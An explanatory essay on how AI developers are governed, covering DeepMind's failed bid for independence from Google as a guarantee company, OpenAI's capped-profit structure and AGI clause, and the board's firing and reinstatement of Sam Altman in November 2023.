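Ending founder control would hand the decision to large investment funds. In theory, these funds have a reason to care about harm to outsiders, because they own shares in almost every listed company and a disaster caused by one AI developer would damage their other holdings. But the 2026 votes at Alphabet and Meta give little sign that they act on it, since most votes not held by the founders were cast against even proposals for a report. Some funds may have judged the particular proposals poorly written or unnecessary, which would not show indifference to AI risk. Still, a company that gave each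 share one vote would depend on those funds to raise the subject, and so far they have left it mostly to small religious, ethical and political investors.

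## DeepMind's plan to become a company limited by guarantee

DeepMind's founders did not want their company to answer to shareholders. After Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, they spent years negotiating to move it into a separate legal body, which they eventually planned to make a company limited by guarantee. Google ended the talks in 2021. No frontier AI developer uses this form today, so the best evidence on whether such a company could raise enough money comes from two British utilities that have no shareholders and borrowed billions of pounds.

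### Members instead of shareholders

The UK's Companies Act 2006 sets the rules for guarantee companies. Each member promises to help with the company's debts, and that promise lasts until a year after the member leaves. The government's model articles limit the amount to £1. A British company's articles are its rulebook and serve the same purpose as a Delaware charter and bylaws. Members pay nothing in advance, so the guarantee gives the company no money to spend.

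Members have one vote each unless the articles provide otherwise. A simple majority can remove a director at a general meeting, and a three-quarters majority can amend the articles. Under the model articles, either the members or the existing directors can appoint new directors, the directors must approve every new member, and members cannot transfer their membership. An investor therefore could not buy control, and would have to persuade the directors to admit her as a member with a single vote.

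A company can depart from these defaults by giving some members extra votes, and it can have only one member. If Google had been the sole member of a new DeepMind, it could have dismissed the directors as easily as before. The guarantee form prevents outsiders from buying control, but it protects a public purpose only if the original members care about that purpose.

The Act also rules out equity. A new guarantee company cannot have share capital, divide its business into "interests" that serve the same purpose, or give outsiders a right to part of its distributable profits. Investors can lend it money and customers can pay for its services, but nobody can buy a stake that grows with the company. It also cannot offer its staff stock options, which would be a serious handicap in AI, where competition for researchers is intense. The journalist Parmy Olson said in a 2024 interview on the podcast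 Keen On America that DeepMind had sold itself partly because larger companies were offering its scientists two or three times their pay.

The Act does not prohibit a guarantee company from paying profits to its members, but most such companies forbid it in their articles and require any surplus to go toward their purpose. Founders can entrench the ban, for instance by requiring more than the usual three-quarters vote to change it, but the members can still remove it if they all agree.

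The articles can also include an objects clause, which restricts the company to a stated purpose, such as developing AI safely for the public. Directors of an ordinary British company must promote its success for the benefit of its members, while considering employees, the community and the environment. But if a company exists for a purpose other than benefiting its members, section 172 of the Act makes achieving that purpose the directors' duty. Unlike directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation, they don't have to balance that purpose against investors' returns.

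Outside the board, only members can enforce this duty. A member can ask a court to stop the directors from going beyond the company's objects or, with the court's permission, can sue them on the company's behalf. If the directors admit only their friends as members, nobody may be willing to enforce even a strict objects clause.

Charities and community interest companies face more supervision than ordinary guarantee companies. A guarantee company is a charity if its purposes are exclusively charitable and benefit the public. In England and Wales, the Charity Commission can investigate a charity, remove its trustees and refuse changes to its purposes. A community interest company can be limited by shares or by guarantee, and must satisfy a regulator that it benefits the community. Its asset lock prevents it from giving its property away to private owners, and if it has shares, its dividends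 are generally capped at 35 percent of distributable profits. A guarantee company that is neither has no special regulator and no statutory lock, although its articles can include one.

### The ethics board in the 2014 sale

Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or surpass people at most intellectual tasks. According to Olson's interview, Facebook offered $800 million for the company, but Mark Zuckerberg refused to accept an ethics board with independent members and legal control of any AGI. Google offered $650 million and accepted the board.

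*DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843, puts the price at $600 million and describes the promise in more detail. The two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it, so that Google could not take it unilaterally. This account comes from one unnamed person familiar with the deal. A second unnamed source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, and neither company has published it.

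Olson, by contrast, said in her interview that the board "never actually happened." Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes a single meeting of a Google safety council at SpaceX, attended by Musk, Hassabis and Google's Larry Page. Musk's chief of staff said Musk came away thinking the council was a sham. The accounts are consistent if the contract existed but the board never did any regular work. In that case, DeepMind had a legal right that nobody could use. The right also covered only AGI, and reporters have not established who would have decided that a system qualified.

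DeepMind set up a review panel for its health projects, which used data from British hospitals. The Oxford Martin School, a research center at Oxford University, noted that this panel was public and first met in June 2016, while the main ethics board had made no visible progress. The panel, whose members included the editor of the medical journal The Lancet, planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement.

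The health panel could criticize DeepMind but could not stop it. According to several people who spoke to Hodson, one member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was mostly for show. He had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it did not recall this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, defended it by saying that its members, unlike ordinary directors, were free to speak in public. In November 2018 Google moved DeepMind's health division into its own health division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals only three days' notice. DeepMind said that no contract would move without the hospital's consent, so the hospitals had a contractual veto that the panel lacked.

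### The plan for a separate company

The fullest account of the autonomy talks comes from Olson (2025), in *Dominavimas*, the Lithuanian edition of her book *Supremacy*. Much of it rests on former employees and other unnamed sources. Google reorganized in 2015 under a new parent, Alphabet, which let some ventures operate as separate companies. Its executives offered DeepMind the same status, with its own profit and loss accounts. They later withdrew the offer because AI had become too important to Google's business.

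Google's executives then proposed a compromise. DeepMind would partly separate from the group and have its own trustees to oversee the creation of superintelligence, while Alphabet would keep part of the ownership. Google signed a term sheet, an outline of the intended deal, promising to fund DeepMind for ten years. Olson put the sum at $15 billion in her interview. Hassabis told colleagues more than once that Sundar Pichai, now the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, had signed it himself. But the term sheet was not legally binding. DeepMind's founders hired investment bankers and two London law firms to plan the separation, and flew the whole staff to Scotland to announce it.

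Olson gives the founders' name for the new body as "global interest company" in her book and "general interest corporation" in her interview. British law has no legal form with either name. Olson's 2021 Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, said one of the founders' ideas was a legal structure that nonprofits use. In September 2021 Business Insider identified the structure as a company limited by guarantee and reported that Alphabet would have had to keep DeepMind's technology out of weapons and surveillance. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

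Olson's book describes two boards. The operating board would have run the company by majority vote, with nine members:

- DeepMind's three founders;
- Page, Sergey Brin and Pichai from Google;
- three independent commercial directors.

Neither side would have had a majority, so if the founders and Google disagreed, each would have needed two of the three independent directors to win. The power to appoint those directors would therefore have decided who controlled DeepMind, but the published accounts don't identify who would have held it.

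The second board would have had six fully independent trustees to make sure that DeepMind kept to its social and ethical mission. DeepMind would have published their names and decisions. The founders approached Barack Obama, former vice president Al Gore and a former head of the CIA, and one source told Olson that several candidates had accepted. The trustees' legal powers are unknown. They could have removed the guarantee company's directors if they had been its members, but would have had little more power than the health panel if they had been only an advisory body.

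Alphabet would have received an exclusive license to the AI advances that DeepMind made to improve Google's search engine. Most of DeepMind's money and staff would have gone to medicine, climate change and similar work. Alphabet could not have kept part ownership, as planned, of a company limited by guarantee, because such a company has no shares. Alphabet could have held shares in a subsidiary instead, or the founders may have considered different structures at different times.

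The plan also depended on Google. British law has no procedure for turning a company limited by shares into one limited by guarantee, so Google would have had to transfer DeepMind's staff, contracts and inventions to a new company. DeepMind also could not have funded itself. Hodson reports that in 2017 it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million, spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million.

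By 2019 DeepMind's annual loss had reached £477 million, or about $660 million, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a May 2021 article in The Verge. The offer of $1.5 billion a year for ten years was generous at the time, since each year's funding would have covered that loss more than twice over. It would not have stayed generous for long, because the entire ten-year sum would have paid for about two months of Alphabet's capital spending in 2025.

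Hassabis told staff on a video call in late April 2021 that the talks were over. (In her later interview, Olson was unsure whether the call was in 2020 or 2021, but her May 2021 report for the Journal dated it to the previous month.) Google's reason, according to that report, was that independence made no sense after it had put so much money into DeepMind. DeepMind said publicly that it had explored different structures over the years and still had "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support." Olson said the vast majority of staff were very disappointed.

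Google had a reasonable argument against the separation. It had bought the whole company, paid for years of losses and in 2019 written off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed to the group. The founders had no right to a separation, only a term sheet and some informal leverage, which came from Hassabis's close friendship with Page and the loyalty of staff who might have left with him. Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019, and Olson thinks that Pichai had no time, and probably little desire, to help one of Google's most valuable units leave. To get a structure that Google could not refuse, the founders would have had to adopt it before the sale.

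### What remains of DeepMind's autonomy

Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in April 2023. The British subsidiary, DeepMind Technologies Limited, is still an ordinary company limited by shares. In its 2024 accounts, the directors state that they have promoted the company's long-term success, as section 172 requires, and describe its work as developing AI for other companies in the group. Alphabet indirectly owns the whole company and can replace its directors at any time.

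A reorganization in August 2026 gave Google's headquarters more direct control. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hassabis became chairman of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. The company presented this as formalizing Hassabis's move away from daily management, and there is no evidence that Google forced him out. Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) reports that several engineers feared the barrier between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said that DeepMind kept its research autonomy. That autonomy is a management policy, so Google can change it without asking anyone outside the group.

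Internal committees now do the work that the founders had wanted to give to independent trustees. When the talks ended, Hassabis told staff that Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives, would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Google DeepMind also has a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council, both run by its own staff. These bodies may know far more about the models than independent trustees such as Obama would have, and they may well give good advice. But their members work for the company they review, and they can't overrule Pichai.

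The terms of DeepMind's 2014 sale may now do little to limit military use of its work. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary, describes an agreement that lets the US Department of War use Google's models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, resigned after trying to prevent it. The commentary argues that Hassabis sold DeepMind on the condition that nothing like this would happen. Outsiders can't check the exact condition without the contract. Even if it was in writing, DeepMind's directors would have to enforce it against the parent company that appoints them, unless the founders had obtained a right to enforce it personally.

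### How two utilities borrowed without shareholders

Glas Cymru, a company limited by guarantee, bought Welsh Water in May 2001. It paid £1 and took on about £1.85 billion of the utility's debt, which it refinanced by selling about £1.9 billion of bonds. It has no shareholders, so it uses any surplus to invest in its pipes, lower bills or build reserves. By the mid-2020s it owed roughly £4 billion and had revenue of about £0.9 billion a year.

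Lenders accepted this because a water company's income is unusually safe. Households in Wales can't switch to another supplier, and the regulator Ofwat sets prices meant to let an efficient company cover its costs and interest. The lenders also took security and wrote limits on the company's activities into their contracts. Shareholders ordinarily lose their money before lenders do, but Glas Cymru had no shareholders to provide that cushion. It began with debt equal to about 93 percent of Ofwat's valuation of its assets, and spent years building up reserves to reduce that figure to around 60 percent.

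Glas Cymru has had between about 50 and 70 members, who are unpaid and have no financial stake. They vote on the appointment of directors and question them at meetings. But the board also appoints the members, on the advice of a selection panel, so the directors help choose the people who are supposed to supervise them. Ofwat has proved a stronger check. In 2024 it found that poor governance over five years had led Welsh Water to mislead customers and the regulator about leaks and water use, and the company agreed to a package worth about £40 million, mostly for customers.

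Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's railway tracks, borrowed far more. In 2002 it took over from Railtrack, a shareholder-owned company that had collapsed. Network Rail was a guarantee company that at first had more than 100 members from the rail industry and the general public, and the government held a special membership. By 2014 it owed about £34 billion. The government guaranteed most of this debt, so lenders hardly needed to worry about the railway's finances.

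| | Debt | Yearly revenue | Why lenders felt safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glas Cymru (mid-2020s) | About £4 billion | About £0.9 billion | Regulated water bills |
| Network Rail (2014) | About £34 billion | About £6 billion, over half from government grants | A government guarantee |

The members had less influence over Network Rail than the government did. In 2012, when the members were due to vote on executive bonuses, the transport secretary said she would vote against the bonuses, and the executives gave them up before the meeting. The rail regulator fined the company £53 million in 2014 for late trains. That September, official statisticians began to count Network Rail as part of the government, largely because of the government's guarantee of its debt, and it stopped borrowing from private lenders. In 2015 the transport secretary became its only member, which gave ministers complete control,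 though Network Rail remained a company limited by guarantee.

A frontier AI developer needs much larger sums. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. In early 2026 OpenAI told investors that it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, more than ten times Network Rail's debt in 2014. A developer would not have to borrow all of this, since customers would pay for some of it and it could rent computers that others had financed. If it borrowed half, it would have $300 billion of debt. Network Rail's debt was between five and six times its yearly revenue, and at the same ratio the developer would need revenue of about $55 billion a year.

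An AI company could now conceivably earn revenue on that scale, but the revenue would be much riskier than water bills. Business customers can switch to a rival's model within days, and no regulator guarantees that prices will cover costs. AI chips also lose much of their value in a few years, whereas water pipes last for decades. Lenders would probably demand high interest, a guarantee from a richer company, or both.

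Heavy debt could also make a developer less cautious. A company financed by shares can skip its dividends, but a borrower has to pay interest on time. A guarantee company would avoid pressure from shareholders, but if it delayed a model for six months on safety grounds, it might miss a payment, and its lenders could then use their contractual rights against it.

Grants or long-term funding from a rich backer would avoid that problem, so DeepMind's founders asked Google for what amounted to an endowment. But this would give the backer leverage. Unless the final contract had been binding and very carefully written, Alphabet could have threatened to withhold the next year's money even after losing every vote on the new DeepMind's boards.

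### AI organizations that use the form

The best-known AI organization with this form is the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It is also a charity, and it does research but does not train frontier models. Much of its income comes from public grants, including £100 million over five years from a government research council. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to its chair demanding leadership changes and a focus on defense, and warned that the government might review its funding. He could apply this pressure without a majority of the members' votes. In September the chief executive announced that she would leave.

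Researchers who leave Google to start companies have not taken up DeepMind's plan. Nolan reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to co-found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Dean said that working outside a public company allows decisions that are not purely in its financial interest. DeepMind's founders had argued much the same. But Dean and his co-founders chose a public benefit corporation, which can sell shares, and Alphabet became a founding investor.

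## OpenAI's capped-profit partnership, 2019 to 2025

Unlike DeepMind's founders, who sought independence after they had sold their company, OpenAI's founders already had a nonprofit in control when they first took investors' money. In 2019 they added a partnership under the nonprofit. OpenAI called this partnership a "capped-profit" company, and it raised about $13 billion from Microsoft alone before OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025.

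### Why the nonprofit wanted investors

Latsonas recounts that OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation dedicated its property to safe AI research and barred any part of its income or assets from benefiting a director or any other private person. The founding donors pledged $1 billion, but *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that tax records show the nonprofit received only a fraction of it. Meanwhile, the nonprofit was paying its lead scientist, Ilya Sutskever, $1.9 million a year, and its computing costs reached tens of millions of dollars.

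Cheap computing from cloud companies helped OpenAI for a while. Documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reviewed by the technology news site GeekWire, show that Amazon had supplied $50 million of computing for $10 million, and that Sam Altman negotiated a $50 million donation of computing from Microsoft in 2016. In 2017 OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers to train a system for the video game Dota 2. After working out the finances, a Microsoft executive called the deal "a non-starter", so OpenAI went to Google.

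A charity can own a business and pay investors for their capital, so the certificate did not rule out a for-profit arm. But the terms have to be fair to the charity. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk at the 2026 trial, said a nonprofit must not create value that makes other people rich while leaving it short of funds (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had a similar worry in March 2018, when he heard of OpenAI's commercial plans. He asked colleagues whether the big donors knew, since he couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back."

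### The entities

OpenAI (2019) announced the new structure in March of that year in a post titled *OpenAI LP*. It had three parts:

- OpenAI, Inc., the original nonprofit, had a board that controlled everything below it and chose its own new members.
- OpenAI GP LLC, which the nonprofit wholly owned, acted as general partner and ran the partnership on the nonprofit's behalf.
- OpenAI LP, the partnership, employed most of the staff, about 100 people at first. Investors and employees were its limited partners.

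OpenAI later rearranged the lower levels. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes them as of September 2025. A holding company pooled the interests of the nonprofit, the employees and most investors. It owned most of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit operating company, in which Microsoft had a minority economic interest. The nonprofit still controlled the business through OpenAI GP, so its control did not depend on the size of its economic stake, and new investors could not dilute that control.

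### What investors and directors agreed to

The paperwork for investors and employees opened with a warning, in a large purple box, that the partnership's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake." The later agreement for OpenAI Global advised investors to view their investment in the spirit of a donation.

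These warnings had a legal purpose, since Delaware law lets such agreements reduce the duties owed to investors. An investor who had signed one would have had a weak case against a board that delayed a product, or gave up profit altogether, for the sake of safety.

Only a minority of the directors could hold stakes in the partnership at one time, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including on any payout. The board had eight members in March 2019, so at most three could have stakes. Three members were employees: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman. Altman's only stake was a small indirect one through an investment fund.

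As OpenAI described it, the rule covered only stakes in OpenAI, not interests in other AI companies. Fan and Nguyen note that Adam D'Angelo, a director, was developing an AI chat platform called Poe, which they regard as a competitor, though D'Angelo does not. Another director, Reid Hoffman, left the board in 2023 because of conflicts with his other investments. His charitable foundation had also been among the first investors in the partnership.

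### The cap in numbers

OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In an example TechCrunch gave at the time, an investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If the investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the remaining $500 million. Leaving aside dilution by later investors, OpenAI had to become roughly 100 times as valuable before the cap reduced the investor's return.

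OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and expected them to be lower because the investments would be less risky. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", according to the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. With a cap of seven times, the same $10 million could return at most $70 million.

Microsoft's investments came to $13 billion with the deal of January 2023. Kahn saw documents that set out who would receive OpenAI's profits after that deal, and in what order:

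| Stage | Who received the profits | Until |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First investors | They had recovered their capital |
| 2 | Microsoft, 75% | It had recovered its $13 billion |
| 3 | Microsoft, 49%; other investors and employees, 49% | Microsoft reached $92 billion and the others about $150 billion |
| 4 | The nonprofit | No limit |

The two 49 percent shares leave 2 percent, which presumably went to the nonprofit. This fits Schizer's testimony that OpenAI had to make $275 billion to satisfy every limited claim under the 2023 agreement, and that the nonprofit's limited claim was $6.08 billion, or 2.2 percent of the total. That claim was 100 times the $60.8 million value assigned to the intellectual property the nonprofit had contributed, the same multiple that the first investors received. Subtracting the nonprofit's claim and Microsoft's $92 billion leaves about $177 billion for other investors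 and employees, somewhat more than in Kahn's documents. Once OpenAI had paid out the $275 billion, every further dollar would go to the nonprofit.

In 2023, Microsoft was very far from reaching the limit on its share of OpenAI's profits. OpenAI would have had to earn about $17 billion in profits for Microsoft to recover its $13 billion, then another $161 billion for Microsoft to reach its limit with a 49 percent share. For 2022, OpenAI projected a loss of $544.5 million on revenue of less than $30 million.

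### Why the nonprofit's claim shrank

Lower caps helped the nonprofit on each dollar invested, but each new investment added a claim ahead of the nonprofit's, and the investments grew much faster than the caps fell. Microsoft's first $1 billion made up 85 percent of all the limited partners' contributions, according to GeekWire, which implies that the others had put in about $176 million. Even with a 100-fold cap, those other partners could have received less than $18 billion in total. Microsoft's later limit of $92 billion was more than five times that amount, although it was only seven times Microsoft's investment.

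The deals were not necessarily bad for the nonprofit, because without the money for computing there might have been no profits to divide. When Musk's lawyer read out the $92 billion figure at the trial, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that the lawyer should also write down "zero" or "negative", because Microsoft could have lost everything.

The rule that raised the profit caps every year is harder to defend. The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which OpenAI did not acknowledge at the time. In May 2026, GeekWire reported that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, shown in court, contained the same rule. Microsoft's cap would have roughly doubled within four years, and it also rose with inflation.

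The effect on the nonprofit depends on how fast the company grew. Suppose OpenAI had $500 billion to distribute, the value that its October 2025 restructuring implied. The table assumes that all the limited claims rose by 20 percent a year from $275 billion. It ignores inflation, earlier payouts and new investors.

| Yearly increases so far | Limited claims | Left over for the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
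| 0 | $275 billion | $225 billion |
| 1 | $330 billion | $170 billion |
| 2 | $396 billion | $104 billion |
| 3 | $475 billion | $25 billion |
| 4 | $570 billion | Nothing |

The company would have had to gain $55 billion in value in the first year and $66 billion in the second to keep the nonprofit's remainder from shrinking. OpenAI grew faster than that, but a company that grew more slowly would have left its nonprofit with little beyond the nonprofit's own small, limited claim.

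One argument for letting a cap grow is that a fixed cap gives investors a reason to want profits quickly, because a fixed sum is worth less the longer they wait for it. A growing cap makes delay easier to accept, including delay for safety testing. But 20 percent a year is a very high reward for waiting. It would raise a 100-fold cap to more than 1,000-fold in 13 years.

Irpan (2020) had asked in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* what would prevent that change. The main safeguard was the nonprofit's board, which could agree to new terms with investors in private. Outsiders could not follow the nonprofit's position, since Microsoft's 2021 investment of up to $2 billion stayed secret until January 2023.

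### The clause on artificial general intelligence

OpenAI also tried to withhold its most powerful future technology from its investors. When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* quotes OpenAI as saying that the nonprofit's board would determine when OpenAI had attained AGI. Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms would not cover an AGI system.

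In principle this clause was a stronger protection than the cap, because it determined who could use a very powerful system rather than who received the money from it. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology, and would refuse any license that went against its mission.

The clause had two weaknesses. Its definition of AGI left much to judgment, because people can disagree about which work is economically valuable and how well a system must do it. The board also had a strong practical reason to delay declaring AGI, because doing so would cut off the company that supplied its computing.

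*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the two companies later added a financial test. Under the reported 2023 agreement, AGI would require systems able to generate the maximum profits due to the earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion. This made the definition easier to apply, but it changed what the clause protected. A system could outperform people at most work and still fall under Microsoft's license if it could not earn enough to pay those investors in full.

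Accounts of the trial differ on when Microsoft gained rights to AGI itself. Luciano-Adams reports that Musk's lawyer dated them to the 2023 agreement, while Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) dates them to the 2025 restructuring. If the lawyer was right, OpenAI had already given up the exclusion of AGI when it was still telling the public in late 2023 that its agreements contained one. The companies dropped what remained of the AGI clause in April 2026.

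### Microsoft's veto

OpenAI's investors had no vote on its management decisions (Fortune, 2025) and did not elect the board. A Microsoft executive testified that his company had "zero voting rights." But Microsoft could still block some important changes alone, because it had made 85 percent of the limited partners' contributions. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, described by GeekWire, lists "Major Decisions" that needed approval from limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money. These included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution.

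This is in tension with a promise OpenAI had made three months earlier. To avoid a dangerous race, it had said it was willing to merge with another organization that shared its values, even if investors received nothing. Under the terms in the memo, Microsoft could have vetoed such a merger. OpenAI could probably still have stopped competing and helped the other organization without merging.

Microsoft could not use the veto to choose a chief executive or order the release of a model. Its influence over those matters came from OpenAI's need for more money and computing power. Under the 2023 agreement, Microsoft could also place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI.

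### The pressure below the cap

The cap could make investors less willing to back an extreme gamble. An investor with a 100-fold cap might have to choose between a safe plan certain to return 20 times her money and a reckless one with a 10 percent chance of returning 1,000 times her money and otherwise nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan would return 100 times her money on average, so she may prefer it. With the cap, it would return only 10 times on average, so she should choose the safe plan.

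A 100-fold cap on investors' returns makes no difference to most decisions about AI models, because the returns at stake are below the cap. If a company can release a model now and return six times its investors' money, or test it for another year and return five times, investors want the earlier release, just as they would in an ordinary company.

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, doubted that the cap mattered much. In July 2019 she wrote to colleagues that it was larger than 90 percent of public companies, and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic." If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to earn far more from its cloud business, Azure, whose revenue the cap did not cover. Fan and Nguyen add that Microsoft provided much of its investment as cloud computing instead of cash, so it could earn a capped return and also gain a major cloud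 customer.

OpenAI's plans became more commercial once it had investors. In March 2019 it said it would focus exclusively on new technology, not commercial products, and hoped to work out how to make a return only after creating safe AGI. By February 2021 Altman was telling Microsoft that he wanted to "make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can." Mira Murati, then a vice president, testified that the most cited goal inside OpenAI in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told her that reaching it was important for Microsoft's continued investment.

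Several former employees told Kahn that Microsoft's money had pushed research toward language models with immediate uses. One said leaders brushed aside real safety concerns, citing the image generator DALL-E 2. OpenAI had limited access to it for fear of misuse, then quickly widened access when rivals launched similar products. OpenAI replied that it had waited until careful testing gave it confidence in its safeguards. Outsiders can't settle that dispute, but the timing is what one would expect if competition played some part.

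OpenAI's leaders also defended the commercial work. Murati argued that releasing products was the only way to learn how people would use and misuse them. Brockman said that Microsoft's sales force spared OpenAI from hiring thousands of salespeople, which would have changed OpenAI's character more than the partnership did. Sutskever accepted that the partnership had created an expectation of useful products, but denied that safety had suffered and said that safety work kept increasing. These are plausible benefits of a rich partner, though they would have been much the same without a profit cap.

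Critics in 2019 doubted that a nonprofit could take on investors without becoming like other start-ups. The cap alone could not prevent this, because it did not reduce what the company stood to lose by making a cautious decision. Any restraint on ordinary commercial decisions had to come from the nonprofit's board, which could refuse a release or dismiss the chief executive, and did the latter in November 2023.

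## The firing and return of OpenAI's chief executive, November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman. Microsoft and the other investors had no vote on the decision, and the board acted within its legal authority. Within five days, the board agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

### Four votes out of six

Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Because the nonprofit controlled the capped-profit company, any four directors could dismiss its chief executive without anyone else's approval. Microsoft learned of the decision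 only minutes before the announcement.

Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left the board in 2023, and the remaining directors had not replaced them. Four votes were therefore enough to remove Altman, which would not have been true earlier in the year. Sutskever testified in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*) that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam."

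In its announcement of the firing, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board," which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement gave no examples.

### The five days

Fan and Nguyen reconstruct the sequence of events from news reports and public statements, as do Fried and Reiter (2026) in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*.

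- Friday, November 17: At noon, the directors told Altman on a video call, without Brockman, that they were firing him. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman could have stayed on as president but quit that day.
- Saturday, November 18: Microsoft, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital and other investors pressed for Altman's return. OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the board.
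- Sunday, November 19: The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. It told staff that firing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission." Late that night, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there.
- Monday, November 20: More than nine-tenths of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow them. Sutskever signed their letter and publicly regretted his part in the firing.
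- Tuesday, November 21: Late in the evening in California, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. He formally resumed his job on November 29.

During the negotiations, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. According to Sutskever's testimony, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. The warnings that investors had signed gave her position some legal basis. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that these were not among them.

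The directors also considered handing OpenAI to a competitor. Sutskever described a call that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had proposed it. He opposed the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive." *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* (Drew) also reports that Anthropic initially expressed excitement. It then raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly. Microsoft could have vetoed such a merger if the 2019 investor terms still applied.

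### Power outside the charter

Fried and Reiter report that 700 of 770 employees signed the letter, while Fan and Nguyen report nearly 670 of 700. Signatures kept arriving during the day, which probably explains the difference. The employees demanded that the whole board resign and that Altman and Brockman return. They also wanted two new lead independent directors, and named Hurd and Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter. They told the directors that they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI."

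Microsoft had assured OpenAI's employees that it had a position for every one of them. This made their threat to resign stronger than most threats of mass resignation, which are usually weak because hundreds of people cannot all find good jobs in the same week. Luciano-Adams reports that Toner testified the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. If the directors had held firm, they might have kept control of a company with almost no staff, while its former employees built similar systems at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority.

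Staff could have restarted their work at Microsoft fairly quickly, because Microsoft owned the computers that OpenAI depended on and had licensed much of OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the agreement gave his company rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, not control over OpenAI, according to Redmondmag's *Nadella Testimony Sharpens Focus on Microsoft Role* (2026). That describes the contract correctly, but if Microsoft had also hired the staff, it would have had much less need for OpenAI itself.

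Microsoft also had a lot to lose. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and that it had taken on "a massive dependency" on OpenAI's research. Courthouse News reports that he tried to hire Altman and Brockman partly to stop them from starting a new company or joining Google or Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft had publicly promised on the first day to stand by OpenAI under Murati. The directors could see how much OpenAI relied on Microsoft's computing power without Microsoft having to threaten to cut it off.

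Many employees also had money at risk. Thrive was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' stakes at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The firing put the sale, and the cash employees expected from it, in doubt. This gave Thrive, which was campaigning for Altman's return, a strong argument to offer staff. Thrive and other investors completed a purchase in early 2024 at a valuation of at least $80 billion.

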